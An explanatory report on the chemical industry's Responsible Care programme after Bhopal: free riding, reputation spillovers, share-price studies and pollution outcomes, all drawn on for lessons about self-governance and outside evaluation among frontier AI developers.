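# What chemical industry certification and shared reputation suggest for the self-governance of frontier AI developers

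## Self-regulation, certification and shared reputation

Industry self-regulation means rules that competing firms set for themselves, usually through a trade association, without legal compulsion. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) mentions hoteliers at Niagara Falls who agreed to limit development that would have spoiled the scenery they all depended on. American nuclear operators founded a safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. One of the most closely studied cases is Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental management that chemical firms wrote after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in India that killed thousands of people. Since 1990 the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), has made the code a condition of membership. Firms graded themselves at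 first, but the ACC later required third-party certification, a formal finding by an auditor outside both the firm and the association that the firm meets a standard.

This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because frontier AI developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) resemble in some ways the large chemical makers of the late 1980s. A few big firms dominate, outsiders cannot easily see how carefully any of them works, and an accident at one could bring suspicion or a new law on the rest. The developers also have an industry body for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which has no power to punish. In September 2026, leading developers pledged to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. The argument still rests on analogy. Researchers have measured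 what happened to pollution, accidents and share prices in the chemical industry, but little research directly compares that industry with AI, and the two differ in ways that could make the analogy fail.

### Why rivals bind themselves, and what goes wrong

Most trade associations lobby and sell group discounts but don't regulate their members' conduct. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found that of the thousands of national associations in the United States, only about seven had written codes of environmental management. Associations depend on dues and risk losing members who dislike their rules. In Nash's account, the pressure to adopt codes comes mostly from outside, and codes appear in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves. A firm in such an industry can clean up its own plants and still face regulation that a careless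 rival provoked.

A firm's size also affects its incentive to protect the industry's reputation. Suppose a good reputation is worth $100 million a year to an industry and costs $20 million a year to maintain. A firm with a third of the sales receives about $33 million of the benefit, so it gains even if it pays the full cost. A firm with one per cent of the sales receives only $1 million and would much rather others paid. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, apply this reasoning, which goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, to Du Pont: a company that large has so much at stake in the reputation of chemicals that it benefits from joining whatever the others do.

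The small firm's attitude is free riding, which means benefiting from others' effort without contributing. A minor chemical maker that stays out of the association and spends nothing on outreach still gains when the members' open days calm the neighbours.

Firms that do join can also cause problems. Adverse selection is the tendency of a scheme to attract the firms that most need its cover, including poor performers. For instance, a company with a bad emissions record might sign the code to deflect questions about it. Moral hazard is the tendency to reduce effort once one is protected and cannot be observed. A member that knows nobody will inspect its plant might put off replacing a worn valve. King and Lenox compare the result to a smoke screen. Without a common code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. The code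 makes firms look alike, and after an accident, a careless member can cite it as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

An obvious remedy is to penalize members that break the rules, for example with publicity, a fine or expulsion. But antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another, and an association that expels members loses their dues. Many economists expect a code without explicit penalties to fail. Other scholars, whose case King and Lenox set out at some length, think informal pressure can achieve much of what penalties would. They argue that chief executives are embarrassed in front of their peers when their firms lag behind, that managers come to absorb the code's values, and that firms learn useful methods from one another at meetings. Both views are plausible in theory, so the disagreement is empirical. The early years of Responsible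 Care are a good place to look for evidence, because the association had a code but hardly used its power to punish.

A self-regulation programme can survive free riding. In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox (2006) used ten years of data from the chemical industry to examine why firms stay in such a programme. The evidence was consistent with members paying to sustain an institution that helps everybody, including free riders, rather than to get benefits that outsiders do not receive.

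### The reputation commons

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) was the first formal treatment of why one firm's conduct affects what people think of another. Outsiders see an individual's past behaviour only imperfectly, so they also rely on what they know about the group. The group's record would be irrelevant if they saw everything. But they must see some of what each member does, or no member would have a reason to behave well, since good conduct would never benefit him.

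Tirole's working paper of 1993 shows how this works in a market where buyers meet a new supplier each period. A buyer can offer a valuable contract, which does the buyer great harm if the supplier cheats, or a safer and less valuable one. Some suppliers never cheat and some always do. The interesting ones are the opportunists, who weigh the gain against the risk. In the simplest version, an opportunist whom buyers will trust as long as his record looks clean stays honest if

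G < δ × x × (B − b)

where G is the extra gain from cheating, x is the chance that the next buyer finds out, B and b are what the supplier earns from the valuable and the safe contract, and δ is the weight he puts on the next period. Say trust is worth 10 more per period than distrust, the chance of exposure is 30% and δ is 0.9. Then the right-hand side is 2.7, and a supplier who could gain 2 by cheating stays honest while one who could gain 3 does not. Halve the chance of exposure and both of them cheat.

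All this assumes that a clean record earns trust. If buyers suspect everyone, they offer everyone the safe contract, and suppliers gain nothing by being honest. Opportunists then cheat, which makes the suspicion correct. Tirole shows that the same population can settle into either state, and that a single shock can move it permanently from the good one to the bad one. Suppose cheating becomes so profitable for one period that every opportunist does it. Those suppliers have spoiled their records, so they lose nothing more by continuing to cheat. Newcomers have not cheated, but buyers cannot tell how long anyone has been in business, and a clean-looking record proves little in a market full of old offenders. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers do better by cheating too, and so do those who come after them. Tirole says that newcomers suffer from the "original sin of their elders".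 A one-period crackdown does not repair the damage in this model, though Tirole presents this as an example rather than a general law. The published article also derives the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

Tirole also considers a case where the public can identify the group but not its individual members. A car buyer doesn't know who assembled the car, but the worker still takes care because the manufacturer can observe him, at least some of the time, and dismiss him. A trade association that could monitor and expel its members would have roughly the same role as the manufacturer. This extension to trade associations is an inference, since Tirole's example concerns a firm and its employees.

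King, Lenox and Barnett, in 2002 work that Barnett and King summarise, applied the idea to firms within an industry rather than people within a firm. They used the term "reputation commons" for a reputation that firms share because outsiders cannot tell them apart, so that one firm's failure harms all. The word "commons" comes from the shared pasture that each herdsman has a reason to overgraze. A careless firm can damage a shared reputation while bearing only part of the harm, although a reputation cannot be used up as pasture can. The loss that one firm's accident causes to other firms in the industry is called a spillover.

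Spillovers also occur outside the chemical industry. Barnett and King cite a study by Jarrell and Peltzman in which one drug company's recall reduced the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. In chemicals, King and Lenox report industry polls in which the public did not distinguish between individual companies and the industry as a whole. People living within a few miles of a plant were the exception, as one would expect from Tirole's reasoning, since neighbours have better information.

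Harm can also spread between firms because regulators often find it easier to apply one rule to a whole industry, a cause that Barnett and King distinguish from ignorance about individual firms. US water pollution rules, for example, often follow guidelines written for whole industrial categories. A regulator might know which firm caused a spill and still tighten the rule for everybody. The two causes can be hard to distinguish in practice, but they call for different remedies. Better information about individual firms should weaken a reputation commons. It helps a careful firm much less if the regulator intends to write a single rule anyway, unless the regulator agrees to treat certified firms differently.

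### When membership separates good firms from bad

A self-regulatory scheme could protect its members by helping outsiders to pick them out as the better firms. Barnett and King, drawing on Michael Spence's economic theory of signalling, list four conditions for this:

1. Something keeps poor performers out, usually rules that cost them more to meet than membership is worth.
2. Good performers want to join, because the reward exceeds what joining costs them.
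3. Someone credible, usually a third-party auditor, checks that members comply.
4. Outsiders can reward or punish individual firms, for instance by buying from one and boycotting another.

A hypothetical example shows how the conditions depend on each other. Suppose customers and regulators treat members better, and this is worth $10 million a year to each firm. Meeting the standard would cost a well-run firm $6 million and a badly run one $14 million, so only the well-run firm joins, and membership tells outsiders which firm is which. If no one checks compliance, both firms can join by signing the code and doing $1 million worth of paperwork. Outsiders who notice will stop treating members better, and the well-run firm will then have no reason to spend $6 million on meeting the standard.

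The chemical distributors' association came close to this design. It voted in 1998 to require on-site audits by an outside company, and Nash reports that nine firms lost their membership for refusing. Customers could check whether a supplier was currently a member, but the association would not publish the names of the firms that had refused, so the last of the four conditions held only in part.

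An association can also help its industry without distinguishing better firms from worse ones. It might lobby against a new law, improve everyone's performance, or ensure that a member explains an accident quickly and candidly. Barnett and King treat this as a rival to the signaling explanation of such schemes, and the two lead to different predictions. If membership works as a signal, members should suffer less than non-members when another firm has an accident. If the scheme works through members' openness about their own plants, an accident at a member should do less damage to other firms than one at a non-member.

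### Self-assessment, audit and certification

People use the terms self-assessment, audit and certification loosely, but the differences matter. In a self-assessment, the firm grades itself against the code and reports the result. In an audit, the firm's own staff, its competitors or outsiders examine its practices or records against stated criteria, and the result may be only a list of things to fix. In certification, the auditor also states formally that the firm meets the standard, and can refuse to do so. Nash ranks the options from private self-review, through reporting to the association and voluntary verification by peers, to compulsory verification by third parties. Penalties form a separate scale, from peer pressure up to expulsion, public disclosure and fines, so a scheme can combine strict verification with weak penalties, or the reverse.

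Audits also differ in what they examine, whether or not the auditor is independent. Many establish only that a management system exists. In Nash's example, again from the distributors, an ordinary verification might confirm that a company had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks. Some manufacturers found this insufficient and negotiated a further inspection that described how workers at the site actually unloaded the trucks. The distributors owned their audit reports and usually kept them from the public, so outsiders learned little more than that a firm had passed.

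### How researchers measure the effects

Two methods carry most of the statistical evidence on these questions. An event study estimates an event's effect from the gap between a share's actual and expected return. Barnett and King first work out how each company's share normally moves with the market, using the 254 days before an accident. This gives the expected return, and subtraction gives the rest:

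abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual drift and b its sensitivity to the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of an accident, a share with no drift and a b of 1.2 should fall 1.2%. If the share falls 3.2% instead, its abnormal return is −2%. The researcher adds up the daily abnormal returns over a short window, in this case up to the fifth day after the accident. A longer window includes price changes caused by harm that takes time to emerge, as the death toll at Bhopal did, but also those caused by unrelated news.

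The method measures what investors expect an accident to cost a company, for example through lost sales or new regulation. It does not measure public trust directly, and it works only for companies with publicly traded shares. The method is also noisy. Barnett and King's models account for only 1 to 2% of the variation in returns, so a single accident shows very little and the researchers have to pool many. Accidents do suit the method in that managers cannot time them to coincide with good news.

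A difference-in-differences comparison helps separate a programme's effect from changes that affect all firms, such as a new law or cheaper equipment. Suppose that firms in a safety programme cut their emissions from 100 tonnes to 80 over five years, while firms outside it went from 100 to 85. Subtracting the outsiders' fall of 15 tonnes from the members' fall of 20 leaves 5 tonnes to attribute to the programme. Barnett and King use similar logic when they ask how spillovers from accidents at association members changed once Responsible Care existed, relative to spillovers from accidents at other firms.

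The answer depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Adverse selection makes that assumption less plausible. If dirtier firms are the ones that join, they may have more cheap improvements still to make, or worse managers, and either would make their emissions change differently from those of other firms, whatever the code required. Researchers can adjust for differences they observe, such as a firm's size or the kind of chemicals it makes, but it is harder to adjust for a manager's private reasons for joining.

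## Bhopal: how one firm's accident cost the others

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas that Union Carbide used to make pesticides, leaked from the company's plant in Bhopal, in central India. Barnett and King put the number of deaths between 3,000 and 10,000 and call the leak the deadliest industrial accident on record. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while others blamed poor maintenance and an inadequately trained employee. According to Amnesty International (2024), the Indian government claimed $3.3 billion from the company in 1986 and settled for $470 million in 1989.

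The executives whom Barnett and King quote saw Bhopal as a problem for the whole chemical industry. Other American chemical makers had a fairly good case that it did not concern them, since only Union Carbide produced methyl isocyanate in the United States. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, had an obvious interest in calling it an industry-wide issue, but Dave Buzelli, a vice president at Dow Chemical, agreed with him. Buzelli said that even if Dow had the best safety record in the world, another company's accident would still hurt it.

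In February 1985 an insurance broker told the trade magazine *Chemical Week* that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no", even to chemical operations that posed no hazard to the public. The National Wildlife Federation's March 1985 resolution, *Hazardous Chemicals*, called on every chemical company operating in the United States to apply the strictest safety rules it faced in any country to all its plants worldwide. Then a similar leak occurred at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, and Jones's *Corporate Killing* treats that accident as deepening the industry's crisis. By October 1985 a Monsanto executive was complaining that even a minor spill made the front page.

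The chemical industry already had a poor shared reputation before Bhopal. When the US government could not work out which firms had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee for the cleanup. A speaker in a National Academies Press volume complained that companies from nearly every branch of manufacturing had contributed to the dumps, but the public associated them mainly with the chemical industry. Bhopal added fear of a sudden catastrophe to the existing worry about slow contamination.

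### What the polls can and cannot tell

Public opinion of the industry got much worse during the 1980s. King and Lenox, using figures from the trade association, report that favourable views fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable views rose from 40% to 58%. *Expanded Public Outreach Program on Responsible Care* (1990), a paper approved by the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the ACC), includes a survey in which the share of people who thought the industry was under-regulated rose from 57% in 1980 to 68% in 1988. Other pollsters put it at 74% by October 1990. Public hostility also cost the industry money. It spent $5 million in 1986 to oppose one Californian ballot proposition on chemicals and nearly $15 million in 1990 to oppose another.

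These surveys are not enough to attribute the whole decline to Bhopal, because none of them compares opinion just before the leak with opinion just after it. The closest is a survey that the American Chemical Society commissioned in the mid-1980s, described in The Scientist's *Americans Like Chemists*. It found that 51% of adults had an unfavourable opinion, compared with 41% in 1980. If the different polls are comparable, unfavourable opinion grew by about ten points in the years around Bhopal and by about seven more by the end of the decade.

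The decline also started much earlier. Du Pont's tracking survey, which the board paper cites, found 56% of the public favourable in 1965 and 14% in 1989. (The same survey found only 37% unfavourable in 1989, so the well-known figures of 14% favourable and 58% unfavourable may come from two different polls.) Hiner (1990), in *Chemical Manufacturers Association Communications Program*, attributed the association's low credibility to a continuing series of incidents. Bhopal was probably the worst of many causes.

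### Share prices in the month after the leak

Share prices are available for every trading day, so they can show what happened right after the leak much better than polls can. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) compared Union Carbide with two groups of American chemical companies. One group used cyanates or isocyanates, chemicals related to the gas that escaped at Bhopal, and the other group did not.

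In the first trading week, Union Carbide lost almost 26% of its value beyond what the market's movement would predict. The companies that used related chemicals lost 1.9%, and the rest lost 1.2%. As one would expect, firms that more closely resembled Union Carbide lost more, but both of the smaller losses barely pass a lenient statistical test (the 10% level). Twenty trading days after the news, both groups had recovered their losses, while Union Carbide was still down by about 26%. Kalra and colleagues think investors marked the shares down partly because they did not know how bad things were, and marked them up again as they learned more.

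A chemical company worth $5 billion that used isocyanates would therefore have lost about $95 million in a week and recovered it within a month. By this measure, the worst industrial accident in history did almost no lasting harm to the other firms in the industry. That seems inconsistent with the alarm among executives, unless the damage took another form. Bhopal might have changed how investors reacted to later accidents.

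### Ninety-two other accidents

Barnett and King tested this possibility with a sample of 735 listed companies that had at least some chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. To find accidents, they searched newspapers and wire services for words such as "explosion" and "gas leak", and found 359 possible cases. Many were irrelevant, such as chlorine burns at swimming pools and overturned tanker trucks, and other reports lacked essential details. That left 123 accidents for which they could establish the date, place, severity and responsible company.

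They then removed 15 accidents that had injured nobody, because these were too minor to affect even the share price of the firm at fault. They removed another 15 that coincided with other company news, such as a change of leadership, and left out Bhopal as too extreme. For the remaining 92 accidents, they calculated the abnormal returns of the other companies over five days, which gave 30,751 observations.

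The companies responsible for these accidents lost 1% of their market value on average, and a further 2.6% if the accident killed an employee. The table gives Barnett and King's estimates of how much other firms lost, particularly those with a plant in the same narrow line of business, after an average accident, which injured three or four people. The dollar figures apply these estimates to an imaginary rival worth $5 billion. The number of accidents in each period is a rough estimate based on that period's share of the observations.

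| Period | Rival's average loss | Loss for a $5 billion rival | Accidents (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | 0.3% | $15 million | 4 |
| Bhopal to the end of 1989 | 1.1% | $55 million | 16 |
| 1990 to 2000, under Responsible Care | negligible | close to nothing | 72 |

The figure for the middle period is surprisingly large. In those five years, an accident at another firm's plant cost a company about as much, relative to its size, as accidents cost the firms at fault over the full two decades. This evidence suggests that an executive was right if he believed in 1987 that his company was paying for other firms' mistakes.

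The evidence for the first row is much weaker than for the other two, because only 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal. Each accident contributes about 330 companies on average, so the 0.3% figure rests on roughly four accidents, or a few more if the early sample contained fewer companies, and one unusual case could change it a good deal. The estimated gap between the first two periods is 0.75 percentage points with a standard error of 0.32, so chance alone could easily move it by a third of a point in either direction. The gap between the second and third periods is 1.02 points with a standard error of 0.15. The study therefore gives better evidence that spillovers shrank after 1989 than that Bhopal enlarged them.

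Even the smaller standard error may understate the uncertainty. Shares in the same industry tend to move together, so the reactions of 330 companies to one accident are not 330 independent observations. A jump in oil prices in the same week, for example, would affect many of these firms at once. Kalra and colleagues discuss this problem, which arises whenever an event study uses the same event date for all its companies.

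The losses are also small compared with ordinary movements in share prices. Across Barnett and King's sample, the standard deviation of the five-day abnormal return is 9.8%, or $490 million for a $5 billion company, though the share price of a company that large would normally vary less than the sample as a whole. Nobody could have detected a $55 million loss from a single rival's share price. Losses are hard to detect even for the companies that have the accidents. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* reports negative abnormal returns after three accidents in four, but the loss is statistically significant in only a quarter of cases.

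Barnett and King's models explain only 1 to 2% of the variation in share returns. Models that predict individual returns poorly can still estimate an average effect correctly, provided that the other influences on share prices do not coincide with the accidents. The low figure does limit what the study can show about firms' motives. Barnett and King are agnostic about whether losses of this size led firms to create Responsible Care, and they think fear of a much larger accident had more to do with it.

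We also can't tell from the study how well Responsible Care would have protected the industry from a second Bhopal, because most accidents in the sample were small and about three quarters killed nobody.

### Whose accidents became less harmful

A fall in spillovers after 1989 could have many causes, since much else changed at the same time. Barnett and King come closer to isolating the programme's effect by examining which companies had the accidents and which suffered from them.

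Before Responsible Care, an accident at an ACC member harmed other firms more than one at a non-member, by about 0.8 percentage points after allowing for the severity of the accident and the size of the companies. After the programme began, this gap closed and slightly reversed. Compared with the late 1980s, the harm from a member's accident fell by about 1.35 points, while the harm from a non-member's accident fell by 0.27 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. For the imaginary $5 billion rival, these reductions are worth roughly $68 million per member accident and $14 million per non-member accident.

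However, members of the programme lost as much as non-members did when another firm had an accident. Barnett and King also found no sign that members fared better when the accident happened at a non-member. So the evidence goes against the idea that membership signalled a safer firm. It also goes against lobbying as the main explanation, because successful lobbying should have reduced the harm from everyone's accidents.

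Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked because it made members more open. Its first code required plant managers to tell their neighbours about their plant's risks and respond to their concerns, and members gave thousands of plant tours. After touring an Exxon plant, a city manager said he no longer had the fears he used to have, though he did not expect all scepticism to disappear. The association also improved Chemtrec, its emergency centre, which connected firefighters and others at the scene of an accident with experts on the chemicals involved.

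Openness could reduce spillovers in two ways. People who already know that a plant stores chlorine, and what the company would do if it leaked, learn less from a leak and have less reason to suspect other plants. After an accident, a quick and frank explanation also leaves people less to guess about. Neither effect requires plants to be safer, which would explain how the programme could help the industry even though its members did not cut their pollution faster than other firms. If so, a similar scheme for AI developers could protect the industry's reputation without protecting the public, a worrying possibility for its advocates.

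Barnett and King acknowledge that they did not measure openness. They knew what the code required and had trade press accounts of what some firms did, but they did not observe how much members disclosed. Other evidence on this point is mixed.

PIRG (1998), a network of campaign groups, telephoned 187 plants belonging to the trade association's members to ask seven basic questions. At 72 plants (39%), callers could not reach anyone to answer. That looks bad for an association whose former president had invited the public to track its members' performance. But only a difference between members and non-members would matter for Barnett and King's explanation. PIRG did not report a comparable test of non-members, who may have been even harder to reach.

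Another possibility is that the association improved its reputation simply by advertising. The Environmental Working Group's *Polling, PR and propaganda* (2001), a hostile account based on the industry's internal documents, reports that the association committed $10 million a year to public outreach from 1991, including $8.5 million for advertising. But advertisements about the whole industry should have softened the reaction to accidents at all plants, not just those of members. Advertising may have helped, but it does not explain the pattern in share prices very well.

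In *Addressing Skepticism about Responsible Care* (2001), Sandman, a consultant who advised the industry on how to talk about risk, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Barnett and King. He writes that the programme had done much better as performance than as rhetoric, and that the industry had more or less given up on persuading outsiders that it meant anything. Sandman was judging by public debate, while Barnett and King were judging by investors. Outreach may have reassured local officials and regulators, whose decisions affect profits, but left the wider public as suspicious as before. The polls give this some support, since the share of Americans who wanted more regulation was still rising in 1990, a year after the association adopted the programme.

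### Other changes around 1990

The largest doubt about the whole finding concerns timing, because the study has to treat Responsible Care as starting all at once, when it was introduced gradually. Barnett and King date the programme's effect from 1990 because the association issued its first formal requirements in late 1989. But some of the association's outreach had started soon after Bhopal, in what the study counts as the period without the programme, and most of the wider outreach that the board approved in November 1990 was not ready until 1991.

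Public policy changed over the same years. From 1987, the federal Toxics Release Inventory required plants with ten or more employees to report publicly their releases of hundreds of chemicals. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued rules on preventing major accidents at plants that handle dangerous chemicals, and in 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency added rules on planning for them. Either kind of policy could have reduced spillovers without any help from the industry. Investors can learn about a plant's hazards from public reports before anything goes wrong, as they are supposed to from a plant tour. Safety rules may instead reduce investors' fear of further regulation. In 1986 an explosion could make a costly new law more likely, and investors would mark down every company that the law might cover. By 1993 much of that law existed, so investors had less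 to fear from another explosion.

Barnett and King did not test these two explanations directly. They did test several others:

- Memories of Bhopal may simply have faded. They added the time since the disaster to the model, and it had no significant effect, although one version of this measure weakened the contrast between the years before and after Bhopal.
- Investors may react differently when accidents come close together. Adding the time since the previous accident, and whether it had killed or injured an employee, did not change the results.
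- Firms that joined may have differed from those that stayed out. The authors first estimated how likely each company was to join, from its size, its focus on chemicals and the emissions typical of its lines of business, and then corrected for this. The main findings survived.
- Particular years may have been unusual for the economy. They allowed each year to have its own average return and again found that accidents at members did less harm once the programme existed.

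The last check, which uses a separate average for every year, is the most useful one for judging the effect of new laws. It removes anything that affected all firms equally in a given year, including a federal rule, from the comparison between accidents at members and accidents at non-members. Any remaining difference is harder to explain by regulation. But the check cannot confirm the overall fall in spillovers after 1989, because the yearly averages absorb any difference between the periods before and after that date. Barnett and King therefore had to leave that before-and-after comparison out.

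Regulation could also explain the members' improvement if it affected them more than other firms. This is plausible because members tended to be larger and in businesses with more toxic emissions, and investors would have learned the most about such companies from public emissions reports. A researcher could test this by comparing members and non-members with similar emissions, or by looking at countries that adopted Responsible Care without an emissions register. Without such a test, the programme is only one good explanation for why accidents at member firms became less harmful to other firms.

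There is less doubt that spillovers exist in this industry. In later work, Brown, Corbet and colleagues also found that chemical incidents in the United States reduce the share value of direct competitors.

### Did membership make shares less volatile?

Barnett (2007), in *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush*, looked at share volatility as another cost of a damaged reputation. Volatility measures how widely a share's returns swing, up or down. Shares can be volatile without losing value on average, but investors may demand a higher return for holding them, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

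Barnett found that the shares of chemical companies became more volatile after Bhopal. Volatility later fell for members of Responsible Care but not for non-members. He deliberately avoided the most common measure of a share's risk, its sensitivity to the market. Union Carbide's sensitivity appeared to drop by half after the leak because its shares were moving with the news from India instead of with the market, so this measure would have wrongly suggested that the company had become a safer investment.

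The rise in volatility after Bhopal is hard to interpret on its own, because volatility sometimes changes across the whole market, as it did in the crash of October 1987. Individual accidents are also unlikely to have kept volatility high for years. Corbet, Larkin and McMullan, in *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility*, found that the effect of incidents involving safety violations mostly fades within two weeks. Comparing members with non-members is more informative, because a market crash affects both. But the two groups differed before anyone joined, and larger firms' shares may have become less volatile for reasons unrelated to membership.

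This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2008 study, in which members gained no special protection, because the two studies measure different things. Barnett and King looked only at the days after other companies' accidents, while a share's volatility reflects all the news about a company, including its own accidents, lawsuits and dealings with regulators. Members' shares might have become steadier because outsiders understood the companies better, and still have fallen as much as anyone else's in the week after a rival's accident.

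If that is right, members received something that free riders did not. This would help explain why firms kept paying for a programme whose main benefit went to the whole industry, a question Barnett and King leave open. They mention another possible reason, which is that chemical companies are each other's best customers, so a large one can press its suppliers to take part. But they had only a few anecdotes to support this.

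## Responsible Care before 2005: self-assessment and no expulsions

Canadian producers started Responsible Care a few years before members of the US trade association ratified it in October 1989. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, describes its spread to more than 30 countries. By the late 1990s the US association had about 180 member firms, which made most of the industry's output.

The code began with ten broad guiding principles. Companies promised, for example, to respond to community concerns, report hazards promptly to officials and the public, and help other companies that handle chemicals. Six codes then set out over 100 more detailed management practices, covering pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), employees' health and safety, distribution, relations with neighbours and emergency services, and "product stewardship" (taking some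 responsibility for how suppliers and customers handle a chemical).

None of the codes set a limit on emissions. King and Lenox point out that the codes specified which functions a firm should perform and which specialists it should employ, but let it choose its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and ranked cutting waste at its source above recycling or treating it. A firm could meet this requirement by redesigning a process to avoid a toxic solvent or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices.

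There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. A plant that bottles industrial gases emits very little, while one that makes artificial fibres from cellulose may emit dangerous chemicals, so a limit that the first plant already meets could put the second out of business. But the flexibility also meant that a firm could comply fully with the code without polluting any less.

### Why the association punished nobody

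Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association with the chief executive's signature. The association did not require anyone outside the firm to verify them. It wrote in one publication that companies "move at the pace that's right for them", though it expected them to report continued progress. The Australian association's version was similar, and Gunningham compares it to letting students grade their own exam papers. He reports that the association sent out the forms and chased firms that did not reply, but did not try to check the answers.

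Even honest reports were hard to compare. Robert Kennedy, chief executive of Union Carbide, complained in 1992 that companies used different formats, time frames and definitions. He wanted a uniform system that outsiders could verify as auditors verify a balance sheet. A vice-president of the trade association conceded that the reports helped get the programme going but did not allow comparison between companies. Lawyers often told firms that might have published better figures not to, for fear of liability.

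The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently acted against the code, but it had not expelled anyone for this when King and Lenox wrote, about ten years after the programme began. It had recently started to contact firms that seemed slow and offer them help. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Antitrust law was one reason the manufacturers expelled no one. Courts and regulators are suspicious when competitors agree to punish another competitor, because they could use the same power to drive out a rival or enforce a price. But antitrust law cannot be the whole explanation, because the chemical distributors operated under the same law and still removed nine firms that refused an audit. The manufacturers may also have had less to gain from expulsions. An expelled firm would stop paying dues and attending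 meetings, but the public would still see it as a chemical company, so its next accident could still hurt the rest of the industry.

Strict enforcement might also have driven away firms that the programme needed. Small companies often had the oldest plants and the least money to improve them. In Australia, an association representing many small companies withdrew from Responsible Care, citing its cost and the risk that a code on informing the public would expose commercial secrets. The programme's supporters argued that firms' attitudes would change gradually and that punishing laggards early would only drive them out.

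Gunningham also considers a more generous view of these firms than the usual free-riding account. Many managers may be willing to do their fair share for the industry's reputation, as long as they are confident that their competitors are doing the same. He calls this an assurance problem. If he is right, the association may not need heavy penalties, because cooperative firms mostly want reassurance. But unchecked self-assessment provides very little reassurance, because a careful firm can't tell whether a rival earned its excellent marks. The lack of verification was therefore the programme's main weakness, whether firms were selfish or merely wary.

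### A public record that the association did not control

Researchers could evaluate the programme only because the government collected its own data. A plant had to report its emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory if it made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. The inventory covers plants that account for over 95% of the chemical industry's production. Most importantly, it includes firms outside the association and predates Responsible Care.

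Firms report their own emissions to the register, so a firm that reports carefully may look dirtier than one that doesn't. The register also doesn't record how much a plant produces, so emissions can fall just because the plant is producing less. It asks for the ratio of this year's production to last year's, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider the answers unreliable in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

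Still, few industries have anything comparable. King and Lenox say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many of them.

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of Responsible Care members in their data grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

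The researchers first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the quantity whose accidental release requires an emergency response. That quantity is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit that year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

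Members were larger than other firms, more focused on chemicals and better known (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies they recognised). They were also dirtier, both because they worked in dirtier sectors and because they emitted more than similar firms in the same sector.

The poor performance of the 1990 members is weak evidence that dirty firms joined to hide behind the code, because many of them had presumably joined the association before the code existed, when membership mainly offered lobbying and other ordinary services. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, since they knew that the code came with membership. They were also dirtier for their line of business than the firms that stayed out. This fits adverse selection, though the same pattern would appear if dirtier firms joined because they had the most to learn. King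 and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid the association with dirty ones.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main models. The difference was fairly small, about a tenth of the typical variation in firms' yearly progress, but statistically significant. King and Lenox then used fixed effects, which remove any permanent difference between firms by comparing each firm with itself at other times. This comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The estimated effect was still negative but no longer significant. For whole firms, the estimate grew from 0.045 to 0.070 on the researchers' scale, but its standard error nearly tripled. For individual facilities, the estimate shrank almost to zero. This test therefore provides no evidence of a benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

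A further test compared the years before and after the programme started. After 1990, non-member firms increased their annual rate of emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. Members' increase was larger when measured by facility, but still smaller than non-members'. These gaps remained significant with fixed effects, which makes this stronger evidence against the programme.

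Even so, the gap does not show that the programme made members complacent. The "before" period covers only 1987 to 1989, the register's first three years. Large, well-known companies might have made their easiest cuts as soon as the register exposed their pollution, leaving less to do after 1990. King and Lenox suggest another possibility, that the programme helped turn outside attention towards non-members. In that case, Responsible Care might have reduced pollution mainly at firms that never joined.

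Over the same years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The association could therefore have truthfully reported large reductions at its members' plants, and an observer who saw only the members' reports might well have concluded that the code was working.

### Allowing for firms' reasons to join

Comparing members with non-members could mislead in either direction. The programme will look worse than it is if firms join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help, and better than it is if they join because they have already planned large cuts.

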